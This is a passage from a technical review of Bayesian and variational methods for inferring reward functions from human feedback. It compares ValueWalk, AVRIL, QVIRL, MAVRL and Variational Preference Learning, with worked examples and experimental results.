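ValueWalk also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant but plausible moves. To separate the effects of the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues added Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to PolicyWalk as well. On a gridworld with 144 states, the original PolicyWalk took 246 seconds per effective sample (a count that allows for similarity between successive samples), the upgraded version took 18 seconds, and ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds. On a grid with nine states, where all the samplers could run long enough, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching posteriors.

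Those samples also show what a true posterior looks like. The expert in the small grid heads for a goal square that ends the task. It may do this because the goal is good, or because every other square is bad and reaching the goal avoids them. The goal's reward can therefore be negative, but only if other rewards are negative too. Some rewards have lopsided distributions and several pairs are tightly correlated, so a separate bell curve for each state would misrepresent the posterior.

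ValueWalk remains slow outside small grids. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, it took between 2 and 19 hours to train, mostly on a graphics processor, while a variational method took one to five minutes.

### AVRIL: a distribution over rewards and a single Q-function

That faster method was AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), which Chan and van der Schaar designed for settings such as medicine, where an algorithm cannot experiment on patients and can learn only from records. Its encoder gives each reward a mean and a variance. In the basic version, the prior for each reward is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

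An exact ELBO would require drawing a reward function from the encoder, solving for its optimal Q-values and working out how those Q-values would change if the encoder changed. Chan and van der Schaar considered this impractical, so they train a second network, Q_θ, which gives one Q-value for each state and action, and predict the expert's choices from those values. They connect this network to the encoder with a constraint. For each step in the demonstrations, the Q-network implies a reward of Q_θ(s, a) − γQ_θ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The constraint requires this implied reward to be reasonably likely under the encoder's distribution.

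The full objective, which training maximises over both networks, is a sum over the recorded steps:

Σ { log [exp(βQ_θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ_θ(s, b))] − KL(q_φ(R(s, a)) ‖ p(R(s, a))) + λ log q_φ(Q_θ(s, a) − γQ_θ(s′, a′)) }

The first term is the log-probability of the expert's action. Used alone, it would give behavioural cloning, which copies actions without inferring a reward. The KL term keeps the encoder's distribution q_φ close to the prior p. The last term penalises the networks for violating the Bellman equation, and the weight λ sets the strength of this soft constraint.

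Chan and van der Schaar call the step to a single Q-network "theoretically suspect", because each reward function has its own Q-values and one network cannot represent them all. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adds the objection that AVRIL's reward keeps changing while the Q-network trains, whereas Q-learning normally works with a fixed reward. The paper still starts from AVRIL's objective, as does MAVRL, which extends that objective to other kinds of feedback.

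On records of intensive-care patients, AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the other methods Chan and van der Schaar compared. On a gridworld, its standard deviation was largest in the squares the expert had rarely visited, as it should be. Neither result shows whether the standard deviations are the right size.

(A variational bound does not by itself provide a posterior over rewards. Gui and Doshi (2023), in *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, approximate the probability that an action is optimal, and use the result to train a reward function. Their approximation is reliable only when the reward has a small variance, so that variance does not measure what the demonstrations leave open.)

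### Why a single Q-function shrinks the posterior

A demonstration shows which actions the expert prefers in a state, but not how good the state is overall. Q-values of 5, 4 and 1 give the same choice probabilities as 15, 14 and 11. If the best Q-value in the next state is 4 and γ is 0.9, the reward for the best action is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 with the first set and 15 − 3.6 = 11.4 with the second. A faithful posterior includes both possibilities, as far as the prior allows. AVRIL's Q-network outputs only one set of values, which implies one reward, and the constraint pulls the encoder's distribution towards that reward. Bajgar and colleagues identify this as the reason AVRIL's reward distributions are too narrow. In their nine-state grid, the true rewards of the goal and of an obstacle were both extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior.

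A simple case shows what determines the width. Suppose the Q-network implies a reward of exactly 0, the prior mean. The encoder's mean is then also 0, and the parts of the objective that depend on its variance σ² are

−½(σ² − log σ²) − ½λ log σ²

This is largest when σ² = 1 − λ. The distribution keeps 90% of the prior variance when λ = 0.1 and 10% when λ = 0.9, and the best variance is zero when λ ≥ 1. The number of demonstrations does not affect the best variance, because each repeated step adds one KL term and one constraint term in the same proportion. The width therefore depends only on λ, which the researcher chooses, whereas a true posterior narrows as evidence accumulates.

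The threshold also depends on how an implementation counts the KL term and the constraint. In a grid with one reward per state and five actions, counting the KL term once per state and the constraint once per action would bring the variance to zero at λ = 0.2. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a collapse near that value. On a nine-state grid with a prior standard deviation of 66, AVRIL's posterior was close to the prior at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where MCMC gave values between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states. Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing λ, and someone with real demonstrations would have no MCMC posterior to tune it against.

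### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces QVIRL, which keeps the speed of variational inference but, like ValueWalk, puts the distribution on the optimal Q-values. Its encoder takes a state and an action and returns a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding (a short list of numbers). These outputs define a joint normal distribution over the Q-values of any set of state–action pairs, in which pairs with similar embeddings have highly correlated Q-values.

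The correlations are important because demonstrations say little about the level of the Q-values and because the Bellman equation ties each Q-value to the ones that follow. When an action leads to one certain next state, with value V, the variance of its reward is

Var(R) = Var(Q) − 2γ Cov(Q, V) + γ² Var(V)

Suppose Q and V each have a standard deviation of 3 and γ is 0.9. The reward then has a standard deviation of 4.0 if Q and V are independent, but only 1.3 if their correlation is 0.9, because most of the uncertainty is about a level they share and largely cancels. A method that ignored this correlation would overstate the reward's standard deviation by a factor of three.

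#### The maximum

The value V is the largest Q-value in the next state, and the maximum of several normal variables does not follow a normal distribution. QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two Q-values with means μ_1 and μ_2, the mean of the maximum is exactly

μ_1 Φ(ν) + μ_2 Φ(−ν) + ω φ(ν)

where ω is the standard deviation of the difference between the Q-values, ν = (μ_1 − μ_2)/ω, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of a standard normal variable. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method treats the result as a normal variable, takes its maximum with the next action's Q-value and continues until it has covered all the actions.

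If two independent Q-values have means of 5 and 4 and standard deviations of 1, their maximum has a mean of 5.20 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The mean is above 5 because the second action sometimes has the higher Q-value. A simpler rule uses the Q-value of whichever action has the higher mean, which gives a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. This would overestimate the reward of the preceding step by 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. In a nine-state test, the simpler rule caused visible error only in two states where the best next action was in doubt.

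#### The likelihood

QVIRL also needs the probability of each action when the Q-values are uncertain, which means averaging the Boltzmann formula over a normal distribution. This average has no closed form. Sampling it made training slow and unstable, so QVIRL uses an approximation:

P(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ_b exp(−βm_b / √(1 + 3β²v_b/π²))

Here m_b is the mean advantage of action a over action b, and v_b is the variance of that advantage. Uncertainty shrinks the advantage and moves the probabilities closer together. With mean Q-values of 5 and 4 and β = 1, the better action has a probability of 73% if the Q-values are certain. If the Q-values are independent with standard deviations of 1, the probability is 69%. If they instead have a correlation of 0.9, it is 73% again, because the gap between the Q-values is nearly certain even though the Q-values themselves are not.

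Training maximises the sum of the log-probabilities of the expert's actions, minus the KL divergence between the implied reward distribution and the prior. This objective differs slightly from the ELBO because QVIRL takes the log of the average probability over Q-values instead of averaging the log-probabilities. If two equally likely sets of Q-values give the expert's action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the ELBO's term is −0.40 and QVIRL's is −0.36. QVIRL therefore penalises spread in the Q-values a little less. That may offset variational inference's tendency to understate variance, but the objective is no longer a strict lower bound on the log-evidence.

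### Checking the posteriors against MCMC

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares the two variational methods on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds. Each square's reward comes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. A simulated expert with β = 2 provides five demonstrations of five steps each, so at least 39 of the 64 squares never appear in them. ValueWalk supplies 5,000 samples from the true posterior as a reference.

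The researchers adapted AVRIL to use the known layout of the grid because the original version updates only the states in the demonstrations. They also gave AVRIL an advantage that ordinary users would not have by choosing the λ that brought it closest to ValueWalk on ten separate grids.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
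| Log-density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's action predictions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The distance between reward posteriors is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move, on average, along the reward scale to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between action predictions is total variation, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that don't overlap.

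AVRIL is badly overconfident, with nearly half of the true rewards falling outside its 90% intervals. QVIRL's coverage of 90.1% is close to ideal, but it is weak evidence of accurate inference because the rewards were drawn from the same normal distribution that the methods used as their prior. A method that returned the prior unchanged would also cover about 90% of the true rewards. Its average log-density would be about −2.52, far better than AVRIL's −7.57 and only slightly worse than ValueWalk's −2.43. Twenty-five actions evidently reveal little about 64 rewards. The better evidence for QVIRL is its distance from the MCMC posterior, which is less than a third of AVRIL's.

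AVRIL's action predictions are nearly as close to ValueWalk's as QVIRL's are. A model can therefore predict an expert's actions well and still have a poor reward posterior, so AVRIL's accuracy on hospital records could not show whether its uncertainty estimates were right.

### Acting on the posterior

Uncertainty about rewards should help an agent avoid risks. In a small illustration, QVIRL is given one demonstration, and the agent must decide whether to cross a square with an unknown reward. Under the mean reward, crossing has a Q-value of 8.0 and going round has 5.2, so the agent crosses. If it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the Q-value of crossing drops to 2.7 and the agent goes round.

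The test on 100 grids shows how well this works more generally. For each method, the researchers computed a policy that maximises the average return over its posterior and a cautious policy that maximises the average over the worst 10% of cases (conditional value at risk). They scored both policies against the true reward and against the worst tenth of ValueWalk's posterior. A score of 0 means random behaviour under the true reward, and 100 means the best possible.

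| Policy | Score under the true reward | Score in the worst tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 14.0 |

QVIRL's ordinary policy comes close to ValueWalk's under the true reward, but its cautious policy brings almost no benefit. The cautious policy scores about four points lower than the ordinary one under the true reward, and its 0.7-point gain in the worst tenth is well within the margin of error. QVIRL gets the middle of the posterior roughly right but not the tails, which a cautious agent relies on. Its use of a bell curve may be part of the problem, since true reward posteriors can be lopsided.

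On average, AVRIL's policies do worse than random behaviour. These policies come from planning with the inferred rewards, whereas Chan and van der Schaar choose actions directly from the Q-network, so the scores measure the quality of AVRIL's rewards more than its usefulness for imitation.

#### Choosing what to ask

A system can also use a posterior for active learning, choosing the situation for the expert's next demonstration. In the gridworlds, each method could request up to 30 demonstrations, choosing the starting squares expected to give the most information about the reward. QVIRL learned almost as fast as ValueWalk. AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests, as one would expect if its uncertainty does not shrink properly as evidence arrives. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task with too many states to use MCMC as a reference, QVIRL learned much faster from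 situations it chose than from random ones.

#### Larger environments

In Lunar Lander and a simulated motorway, QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods to reach the expert's level, though the others also reached it with more data. The researchers also trained it on two Atari games, using only screen pixels and 20 demonstrations per game, and describe it as the first Bayesian method to learn rewards from raw pixels. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658, while IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that produces a single estimate, scored 20.0 and 740.

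QVIRL also gave the expert's held-out actions a much higher log-likelihood than the other methods did. It scored −2.09 in Pong and −5.19 in Space Invaders, while the others scored −8.79 or lower. But both games offer six actions, so if these figures are averages per action, guessing uniformly would score −1.79. QVIRL was still too confident on this measure, and the other methods were far more so. There is no MCMC reference for these games, so QVIRL's good calibration on small grids remains the only direct evidence about its reward posterior.

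QVIRL has two further weaknesses in continuous environments. In a small grid, it can compare its rewards with the prior in every state, but here it can do so only at sampled points, and its posterior is untrained elsewhere. Uncertainty is most useful in the places the expert never went, so the researchers recommend adding transitions from other sources, such as the learner's own attempts. Sampling also upsets the natural balance between the likelihood and the KL term, so QVIRL needs its own weight, much as AVRIL needs λ.

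### Who ran the tests

Ondrej Bajgar is the first author of both the ValueWalk and QVIRL papers, so the people who ran the comparison had designed both the winning method and the reference. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also found AVRIL's uncertainty unreliable for active learning, comes from the same group. The gridworld test favored AVRIL in some respects, but it was also easy for QVIRL, because the simulated expert followed the Boltzmann formula exactly and QVIRL was given the correct β and prior.

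In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) also found a problem with AVRIL. Their method estimates the likelihood from other tasks whose reward functions are already known. They compared it with AVRIL and PolicyWalk on a grid of four squares, three with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1. PolicyWalk's samples were close to the true rewards, but AVRIL's distribution was almost flat for one of the squares with a reward of 0, even after they gave it a prior based on the other tasks.

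In that case AVRIL was too uncertain, whereas in Bajgar's tests it was too confident. The width of its posterior depends on λ, so it could make either error. Mandyam and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, and theirs had extra data, but their result makes it less likely that AVRIL did poorly only because of how one group implemented it. QVIRL's good calibration has no comparable outside support.

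## One shared reward from several kinds of feedback

Demonstrations reveal little about states the expert never visits or about how good a state is overall. Other feedback can fill some of these gaps. A rater can compare clips that no expert would produce, and a supervisor who stops a robot shows which behaviour to avoid. Baur and colleagues' method, MAVRL (Multi-feedback Amortized Variational Reward Learning), infers a single reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together.

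### Multiplying the evidence

MAVRL assumes conditional independence, which means that for anyone who already knew the reward function, one response would not help to predict another. The likelihood of all the feedback is then a product:

p(D | R) = p(D_comparisons | R) × p(D_demonstrations | R) × p(D_ratings | R) × p(D_stops | R)

Each factor is the product of the likelihoods of individual responses under the model for that kind of feedback. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, so adding a fifth kind of feedback requires only a fifth likelihood model.

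Suppose two reward functions are equally probable at first. Under the first, trajectory A has a return of 2 and trajectory B has 1, and under the second these are swapped. A rater prefers A to B, then rates A "good" on the earlier three-point scale, where "good" begins at 1.5. With β = 1, the inference goes as follows:

| Evidence | Probability under first reward | Probability under second reward | Posterior for first reward | Mean advantage of A |
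|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Rates A "good" | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The two answers agree, so under the independence assumption they justify more confidence together than either does alone. But if the rater misread clip A, both answers could contain the same mistake. In the extreme case where the rating just repeats the comparison, the correct posterior is still 0.73, and 0.82 is overconfident.

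### Averaging separate models instead

A simpler approach is to train one reward model for each kind of feedback and average their scores. In the example, the average of 0.46 and 0.24 is 0.35, which is lower than the 0.46 estimated from the comparison alone. Weighting the models differently does not help, because a weighted average cannot exceed the higher of the two estimates.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tried this approach with six kinds of simulated feedback. They used ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections (an improved version of a clip), descriptions (a score for a group of similar states and actions) and comparisons between two such groups. They trained a separate model on 10,000 examples of each kind, then either averaged the six predictions or gave more weight to the models with less uncertainty.

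On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single kind. Metz and colleagues suggest that poorly calibrated uncertainty may be part of the problem. In preliminary tests, combining a few selected kinds worked better than combining all six. Differences in units may also matter, because a model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary level and scale, while one trained on ratings from 1 to 10 does not. A plain average can therefore depend on how each model is scaled.

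Metz and Baur are authors of both papers, and MAVRL addresses the weakness directly by fitting one reward model to everything.

### The encoder and the Q-network

MAVRL's encoder takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for that step's reward. The comparison and rating formulas need only a clip's return, which is the sum of the rewards drawn for each step. Demonstrations and stops depend on optimal Q-values, so MAVRL also uses AVRIL's Q-network, Q_φ, and the soft Bellman constraint that links Q_φ to the encoder.

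Training maximises

Σ_m avg_m E[log p_m(y | R, Q_φ)] − λ_KL KL(q_θ ‖ p) + λ_TD avg log q_θ(Q_φ(s, a) − γQ_φ(s′, a′))

Here m indexes the kinds of feedback, avg_m averages over the responses y of kind m, and E averages over rewards drawn from the encoder's distribution q_θ. The prior p is a standard normal for each reward, and the last term is AVRIL's Bellman penalty, averaged over the recorded steps.

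Each training step starts with a small batch of every kind of feedback. Suppose the batch includes a comparison of two-step clips A and B, and the rater chose A. The encoder gives A's steps mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 and B's steps 0.1 and 0.3, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying random noise of 0.2, −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 by the standard deviation and adding it to the means gives rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The returns are 1.0 for A and 0.7 for B, so with β = 1 the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.574. The loss, the negative log of this probability, is 0.55.

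The batch also includes a demonstrated step in which the expert chose the best of three actions with Q-values of 5, 4 and 1. That choice has a probability of 0.72 and a loss of 0.33. If the expert's next action has a Q-value of 6 and γ is 0.9, the Q-network implies a reward of −0.4 for the step. If the encoder gives that reward a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, the Bellman loss is 1.10 and the KL penalty is 0.02. The algorithm multiplies the Bellman loss and the KL penalty by their weights, adds up all the losses and adjusts both networks to reduce the total.

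The comparison loss changes the encoder directly, but the demonstration loss changes only the Q-network. Demonstrations and stops can influence the reward only through the Bellman term, so the encoder would learn nothing from them if λ_TD were zero.

That term has its own problem because it uses whichever action the agent took next. AVRIL is trained only on an expert's actions, which are mostly the best ones. MAVRL also applies the term to the clips used for comparisons, ratings and stops, and in the gridworld experiments those clips came from random behaviour. Suppose the first step has a Q-value of 5, the next state offers one action worth 6 and another worth 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. The implied reward for the first step is −0.4 if the agent then takes the better action and 3.2 if it takes the worse one. The true reward is the same either way, so the networks can't fit both cases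 exactly.

### Six simulated tasks

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three gridworlds (cliff, sparse and trap) and three control tasks: swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). They simulated all the feedback, mostly with the likelihood models and noise levels that MAVRL assumes, so the test conditions were favourable. They trained a policy on each inferred reward and scored the policy under the true reward, where 0 means random behaviour and 100 means roughly optimal.

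An early version of the paper used a fixed amount of each kind of feedback. In the gridworlds, this was 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 1 demonstration and 256 stops, so the combined model learned from 385 responses while the model trained only on comparisons learned from 64. The conference version adds a fairer test that gives every model the same total number of responses, 256 in Lunar Lander and 64 elsewhere, and uses a search to divide them among the available kinds of feedback.

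| Task | Fixed amounts: best single kind | Fixed amounts: all four | Equal totals: best single kind | Equal totals: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 62.6 (demonstrations) | 90.8 | 61.6 (ratings) | 61.9 |
| Sparse | 65.0 (demonstrations) | 70.0 | 70.0 (comparisons) | 52.9 |
| Trap | 60.5 (ratings) | 83.1 | 74.5 (comparisons) | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.5 (demonstrations) | 98.8 | 99.8 (ratings or stops) | 99.8 |
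| CartPole | 69.8 (ratings) | 87.5 | 100.0 (any) | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.6 (demonstrations) | 80.4 | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 112.4 |

When the amount of each kind of feedback is fixed, the combined model does better than a model using any one kind alone in four of the six tasks. When the total amount of feedback is equal, it never clearly beats the best single kind, and on the trap grid it does much worse than comparisons alone. The conference paper's plain-language summary claims that combining feedback "reliably beat using any single type alone", but that holds only when the combined model also gets more feedback.

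Combining two kinds of feedback helped on some grids. With the same total number of feedback items, demonstrations and ratings together scored 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse grid, better than any single kind. The search was also free to give the four-way model almost nothing but comparisons on the trap grid, so the model's score of 46.3 there partly reflects the search's failure to find a good split. The same number of items can also take different amounts of effort to provide, because a whole demonstration counts the same as a single comparison.

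Sometimes collecting more of the same feedback works at least as well as adding other kinds. In the early fixed-amount tests on the trap grid, doubling the ratings from 64 to 128 raised the ratings-only model's score from 60.5 to 91.9. Adding all the other kinds of feedback to the original 64 ratings raised it only to 83.1.

#### Distance to the true reward

A policy can perform well even if the inferred reward is inaccurate, so the researchers also measured the EPIC distance between the inferred and true rewards on the gridworlds. This distance is 0 when two reward functions differ only by a positive scale factor, a constant or bonuses that cannot change the best policy, and about 0.71 when they are unrelated. With fixed amounts of feedback, the combined model was closer to the true reward than the best single kind of feedback on cliff (0.47 versus 0.52) and trap (0.43 versus 0.51), but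 farther from it on sparse (0.53 versus 0.49). With equal totals of feedback, the combined model was closest only on trap, at 0.48, even though its policy there was one of the worst.

Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward was only weakly related to how well a policy trained on that model performed. For a simulated humanoid, reward models with fairly low correlation still led to near-expert behaviour.

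An inferred reward should still apply when the environment changes, which is one reason to infer rewards instead of copying actions. Baur and colleagues tested this by changing the environments and retraining policies with the same inferred rewards. They made movement in the grid less reliable, changed the pendulum's proportions, and added wind and gravity in Lunar Lander. After these changes, policies based on combined feedback generally performed better than imitation and policies based on most single kinds of feedback, though demonstrations alone also did well in Lunar Lander.

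Small differences in the table mean little because individual runs vary considerably. The standard errors for the cliff and sparse grids are often above 10 points, and according to the notes to the code release, retraining with the same settings on different hardware can lead to quite different solutions.

### When one source is wrong

The conference version also tests MAVRL when some feedback is much noisier than the model assumes. For comparisons, the simulated rater had β = 0.01, which is almost random, while the model assumed β = 5. For demonstrations, the values were 0.1 and 10. The researchers also added noise to the ratings and simulated a supervisor much less inclined to press stop than the model assumed. These tests used fixed amounts of feedback. With the same amounts of uncorrupted feedback, the combined model scored 100 on both grids. The table gives the share of the clean score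 that each model kept.

| Corrupted feedback | Cliff: that kind alone | Cliff: all four | Sparse: that kind alone | Sparse: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% | 90% | 25% | 90% |
| Ratings | 72% | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| Stops | 35% | 100% | 22% | 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% | 38% | 10% | 50% |
| All four | – | 43% | – | 50% |

The combined model still performs well when the comparisons, ratings or stops are bad. Bad demonstrations alone, however, hurt its performance as much as corrupting all four kinds of feedback, so having good data from the other three made no visible difference.

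The assumed β explains much of this. Suppose one action is truly better than another by 1. A demonstrator with β = 0.1 chooses it only 52% of the time, but the model assigns that choice a probability above 99.99%. One wrong move shifts the log-odds by 10 towards a reward function in which the gap is reversed. A correct comparison between clips whose average rewards differ by 0.2 shifts them back by only 5 × 0.2 = 1, so it takes ten such comparisons to cancel one wrong move, and a demonstration contains many moves.

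In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this. If a person's choice is worse than the best option by Δ, its likelihood under the true reward is at most e^(−βΔ), where β is the assumed rationality level. Assuming too high a β therefore makes the true reward fit exponentially worse after a mistake. Assuming too low a β is safer, because if the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β is.

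They also show how to measure β for each kind of feedback. In gridworlds, they gave a simulated person four known reward functions, collected five responses for each and chose the β that best explained the responses. When feedback was very noisy, this led to much better reward estimates than assuming β = 1. They also found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are noisy enough, even if β is the same for both, which makes MAVRL's dependence on demonstrations more worrying.

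### Who sets the weights?

Baur and colleagues claim that MAVRL removes the need to balance the different kinds of feedback by hand and that it learns how much each should count. The corruption tests contradict the second claim. MAVRL can learn the cutpoints for ratings, but the researchers set the β values in advance, and the model did not adjust them when the demonstrations were nearly random.

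Setting β is a form of weighting. Raising β for comparisons from 1 to 5 makes each answer shift the log-odds between two opposite rewards five times as far, as if the rater had given the answer five times. β still has an advantage over an arbitrary weight, because it describes how consistent people are and researchers can measure it.

The objective as written also weights feedback in a less visible way, because it averages log-likelihoods within each kind of feedback, whereas Bayes' rule sums them over all responses. One demonstration, with all its steps, then counts as much as the average of 64 comparisons. Recording every response twice would leave the objective unchanged but would make a true posterior narrower. The search in the equal-totals test could turn on an importance-weighting option, which may change this balance but is one more setting to choose.

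λ_KL determines how strongly the prior constrains the rewards, and λ_TD determines how strongly demonstrations and stops affect them. The conference version searches for both between 0.001 and 2, along with network sizes and learning rates. The code release lists 66 searches behind each main table, one for each of 11 feedback combinations in each of six tasks. For the equal-totals table, each search tried at least 125 settings with 10 or 20 random seeds each, which implies more than 120,000 training runs if every trial finished.

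These searches chose the settings whose policies scored best in the simulated task, which requires knowing the true reward. Researchers working with real people would not have that score, so they would need another way to choose the weights, such as comparing how well different weights predict held-out responses.

### Uncertainty about returns

MAVRL gives each reward an independent normal distribution. But the uncertainty of a return depends on how its rewards are correlated, and feedback about whole clips creates strong correlations.

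Suppose a clip crosses two squares, each with a reward whose prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a rater reports the total to within about 0.1. The total is now almost certain, but the individual rewards are not, because a high reward on one square could offset a low reward on the other. In the true posterior, each reward has a standard deviation of 0.71. The approximation with independent normals that maximises the ELBO gives each reward a standard deviation of 0.10, because the total of two independent rewards can be nearly certain only if both rewards are.

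| Quantity | True standard deviation | Independent approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of either square | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Total of both squares | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Difference between the squares | 1.41 | 0.14 |

The approximation is reasonable for the clip the rater saw. But an agent choosing between a route through the first square and a route through the second needs the difference between their rewards, and the approximation is ten times too confident about that difference. If the feedback had determined the difference instead, the approximation would be too confident about the total. QVIRL avoids part of this problem by modelling correlations between Q-values.

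MAVRL's main practical advantage is speed. Baur and colleagues report that a training run without a graphics processor takes about 2 minutes on a gridworld and 15 minutes on a control task, and that most of this time is spent retraining the policy. ValueWalk took hours on control tasks.

The evidence for MAVRL's uncertainty estimates consists mainly of gridworld maps. With demonstrations, the variance is low along the expert's path and high elsewhere, and combining all the feedback lowers it across much of the map. These patterns are sensible, but they do not show whether the variances are the right size. Baur and colleagues ran an MCMC baseline, but they compared the performance of the resulting policies, not the posteriors. Good performance does not imply an accurate posterior, since AVRIL, whose Bellman term MAVRL inherits, predicted actions well even though its reward posterior was overconfident.

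## A hidden variable for each person

MAVRL assumes that one reward function lies behind everyone's feedback. If some people want short answers and others want long ones, more feedback cannot make a single reward right for both. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead infers a hidden variable for each person. The method needs several choices from the same person, because one vote for a short answer could be a mistake, while repeated votes for short answers suggest a preference.

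### Variational Preference Learning

Their method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), describes each annotator by z, a list of numbers that stands for whatever sets that person's choices apart. The reward r(s, z) depends on both the state s and the person. In language tasks, s is a prompt together with a response. The Bradley–Terry model then applies to each person separately:

P(s_A over s_B | z) = logistic(r(s_A, z) − r(s_B, z))

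Suppose each person's z is 1 or −1, with equal probability, and a detailed answer has reward z while a concise one has reward −z. Someone with z = 1 chooses the detailed answer 88% of the time, and someone with z = −1 chooses it 12% of the time. A single reward fitted to both kinds of people predicts an even split. But if a person has chosen the concise answer twice, the probability that their z is −1 is 0.98, and the probability that they will choose it again is 0.87.

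In the real method z has between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, and nobody decides beforehand what they mean. The encoder takes a set of labelled pairs D_h from one annotator h and returns a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension. The decoder is the reward network r. For another labelled pair (s_A, s_B, y) from the same annotator, training maximises

E[log p(y | s_A, s_B, z)] − λ_KL KL(q(z | D_h) ‖ p(z))

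where E averages over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z | D_h), and the prior p(z) is a normal distribution. With λ_KL = 1 this is the ELBO for that annotator's choice. Training averages it over annotators and pairs.

The encoder does not take the annotator's name as input, so a new person can label a few pairs and get a personal reward function without retraining. The training data must still record which labels came from the same person.

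For language models, a pretrained model first turns each prompt and response into an embedding. A small network combines the two embeddings in each labelled pair, and an attention layer merges all the pairs into one distribution over z. The reward network takes a sample of z and the embedding of a new response. Poddar and colleagues repeat each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the same person's other answers, which they found essential for larger datasets.

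#### Rewards on different scales

Poddar and colleagues train one policy that takes z as an input. During training, they draw z from the prior and score the policy's behaviour with r(s, z). For a real user, they infer z from that user's labels and give it to the policy.

They found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z, which makes it hard to train one policy for everyone. The scale can drift when an annotator always prefers the same state. A wider reward gap then always fits better, so the final gap depends on when training stops.

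Their remedy replaces the reward of a state with its average probability of winning against a sample of other states:

r̃(s, z) = average over s′ of P(s over s′ | z)

Suppose one user's rewards for three states are 0, 5 and 10, and another's are 0, 1 and 2, so the first range is five times as wide. Replacing each reward with the state's average win probability against the other two gives 0.003, 0.5 and 0.997 for the first user and 0.19, 0.5 and 0.81 for the second. The first range is then only 1.6 times as wide. But this also hides large differences in reward. If the first user's best state had a reward of 100 instead of 10, its average win probability would still be about 1.

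In a maze task, this remedy gave a higher success rate than using the raw rewards or dividing them by the largest reward. Dividing by the average reward made the policy fail badly. Poddar and colleagues call the version with win probabilities VPL-SPO, after an earlier method that uses similar scores.

#### Choosing what to ask a new user

A question on which everyone agrees provides no information about z. Suppose two types of user are equally common, and one type says yes 90% of the time while the other says yes 10% of the time. The answer then provides 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify the user's type. It would provide no information about the type if both types said yes 90% of the time.

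VPL chooses which pairs to ask a person about by searching for the set whose answers would provide the most information about z. It samples many sets of two to eight pairs, runs the encoder on every possible combination of answers to each set (256 combinations for eight pairs), and measures how much the resulting distributions over z differ. To keep the calculation simple, it treats all combinations as equally probable, including ones that no real person would give.

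The search runs once, after training, and every new user gets the same questions, so later questions cannot depend on earlier answers. Even so, Poddar and colleagues found that policies needed half as many questions to reach the same performance as with randomly chosen ones.

#### Results as of 2024

The control experiments used simulated users with conflicting goals. In the maze, each user wanted the agent to reach one of two places. A standard reward model averaged the two goals, and its policy went to the wrong place for everybody. VPL's policy did about as well as one that knew the user's true goal. VPL also beat the other reward models when there were ten possible goals, and when 100 users each had their own ranking of five places to put a bowl. In a tidying task, where some users sort by material and others by function, VPL needed a longer list of questions because some objects go to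 the same place either way.

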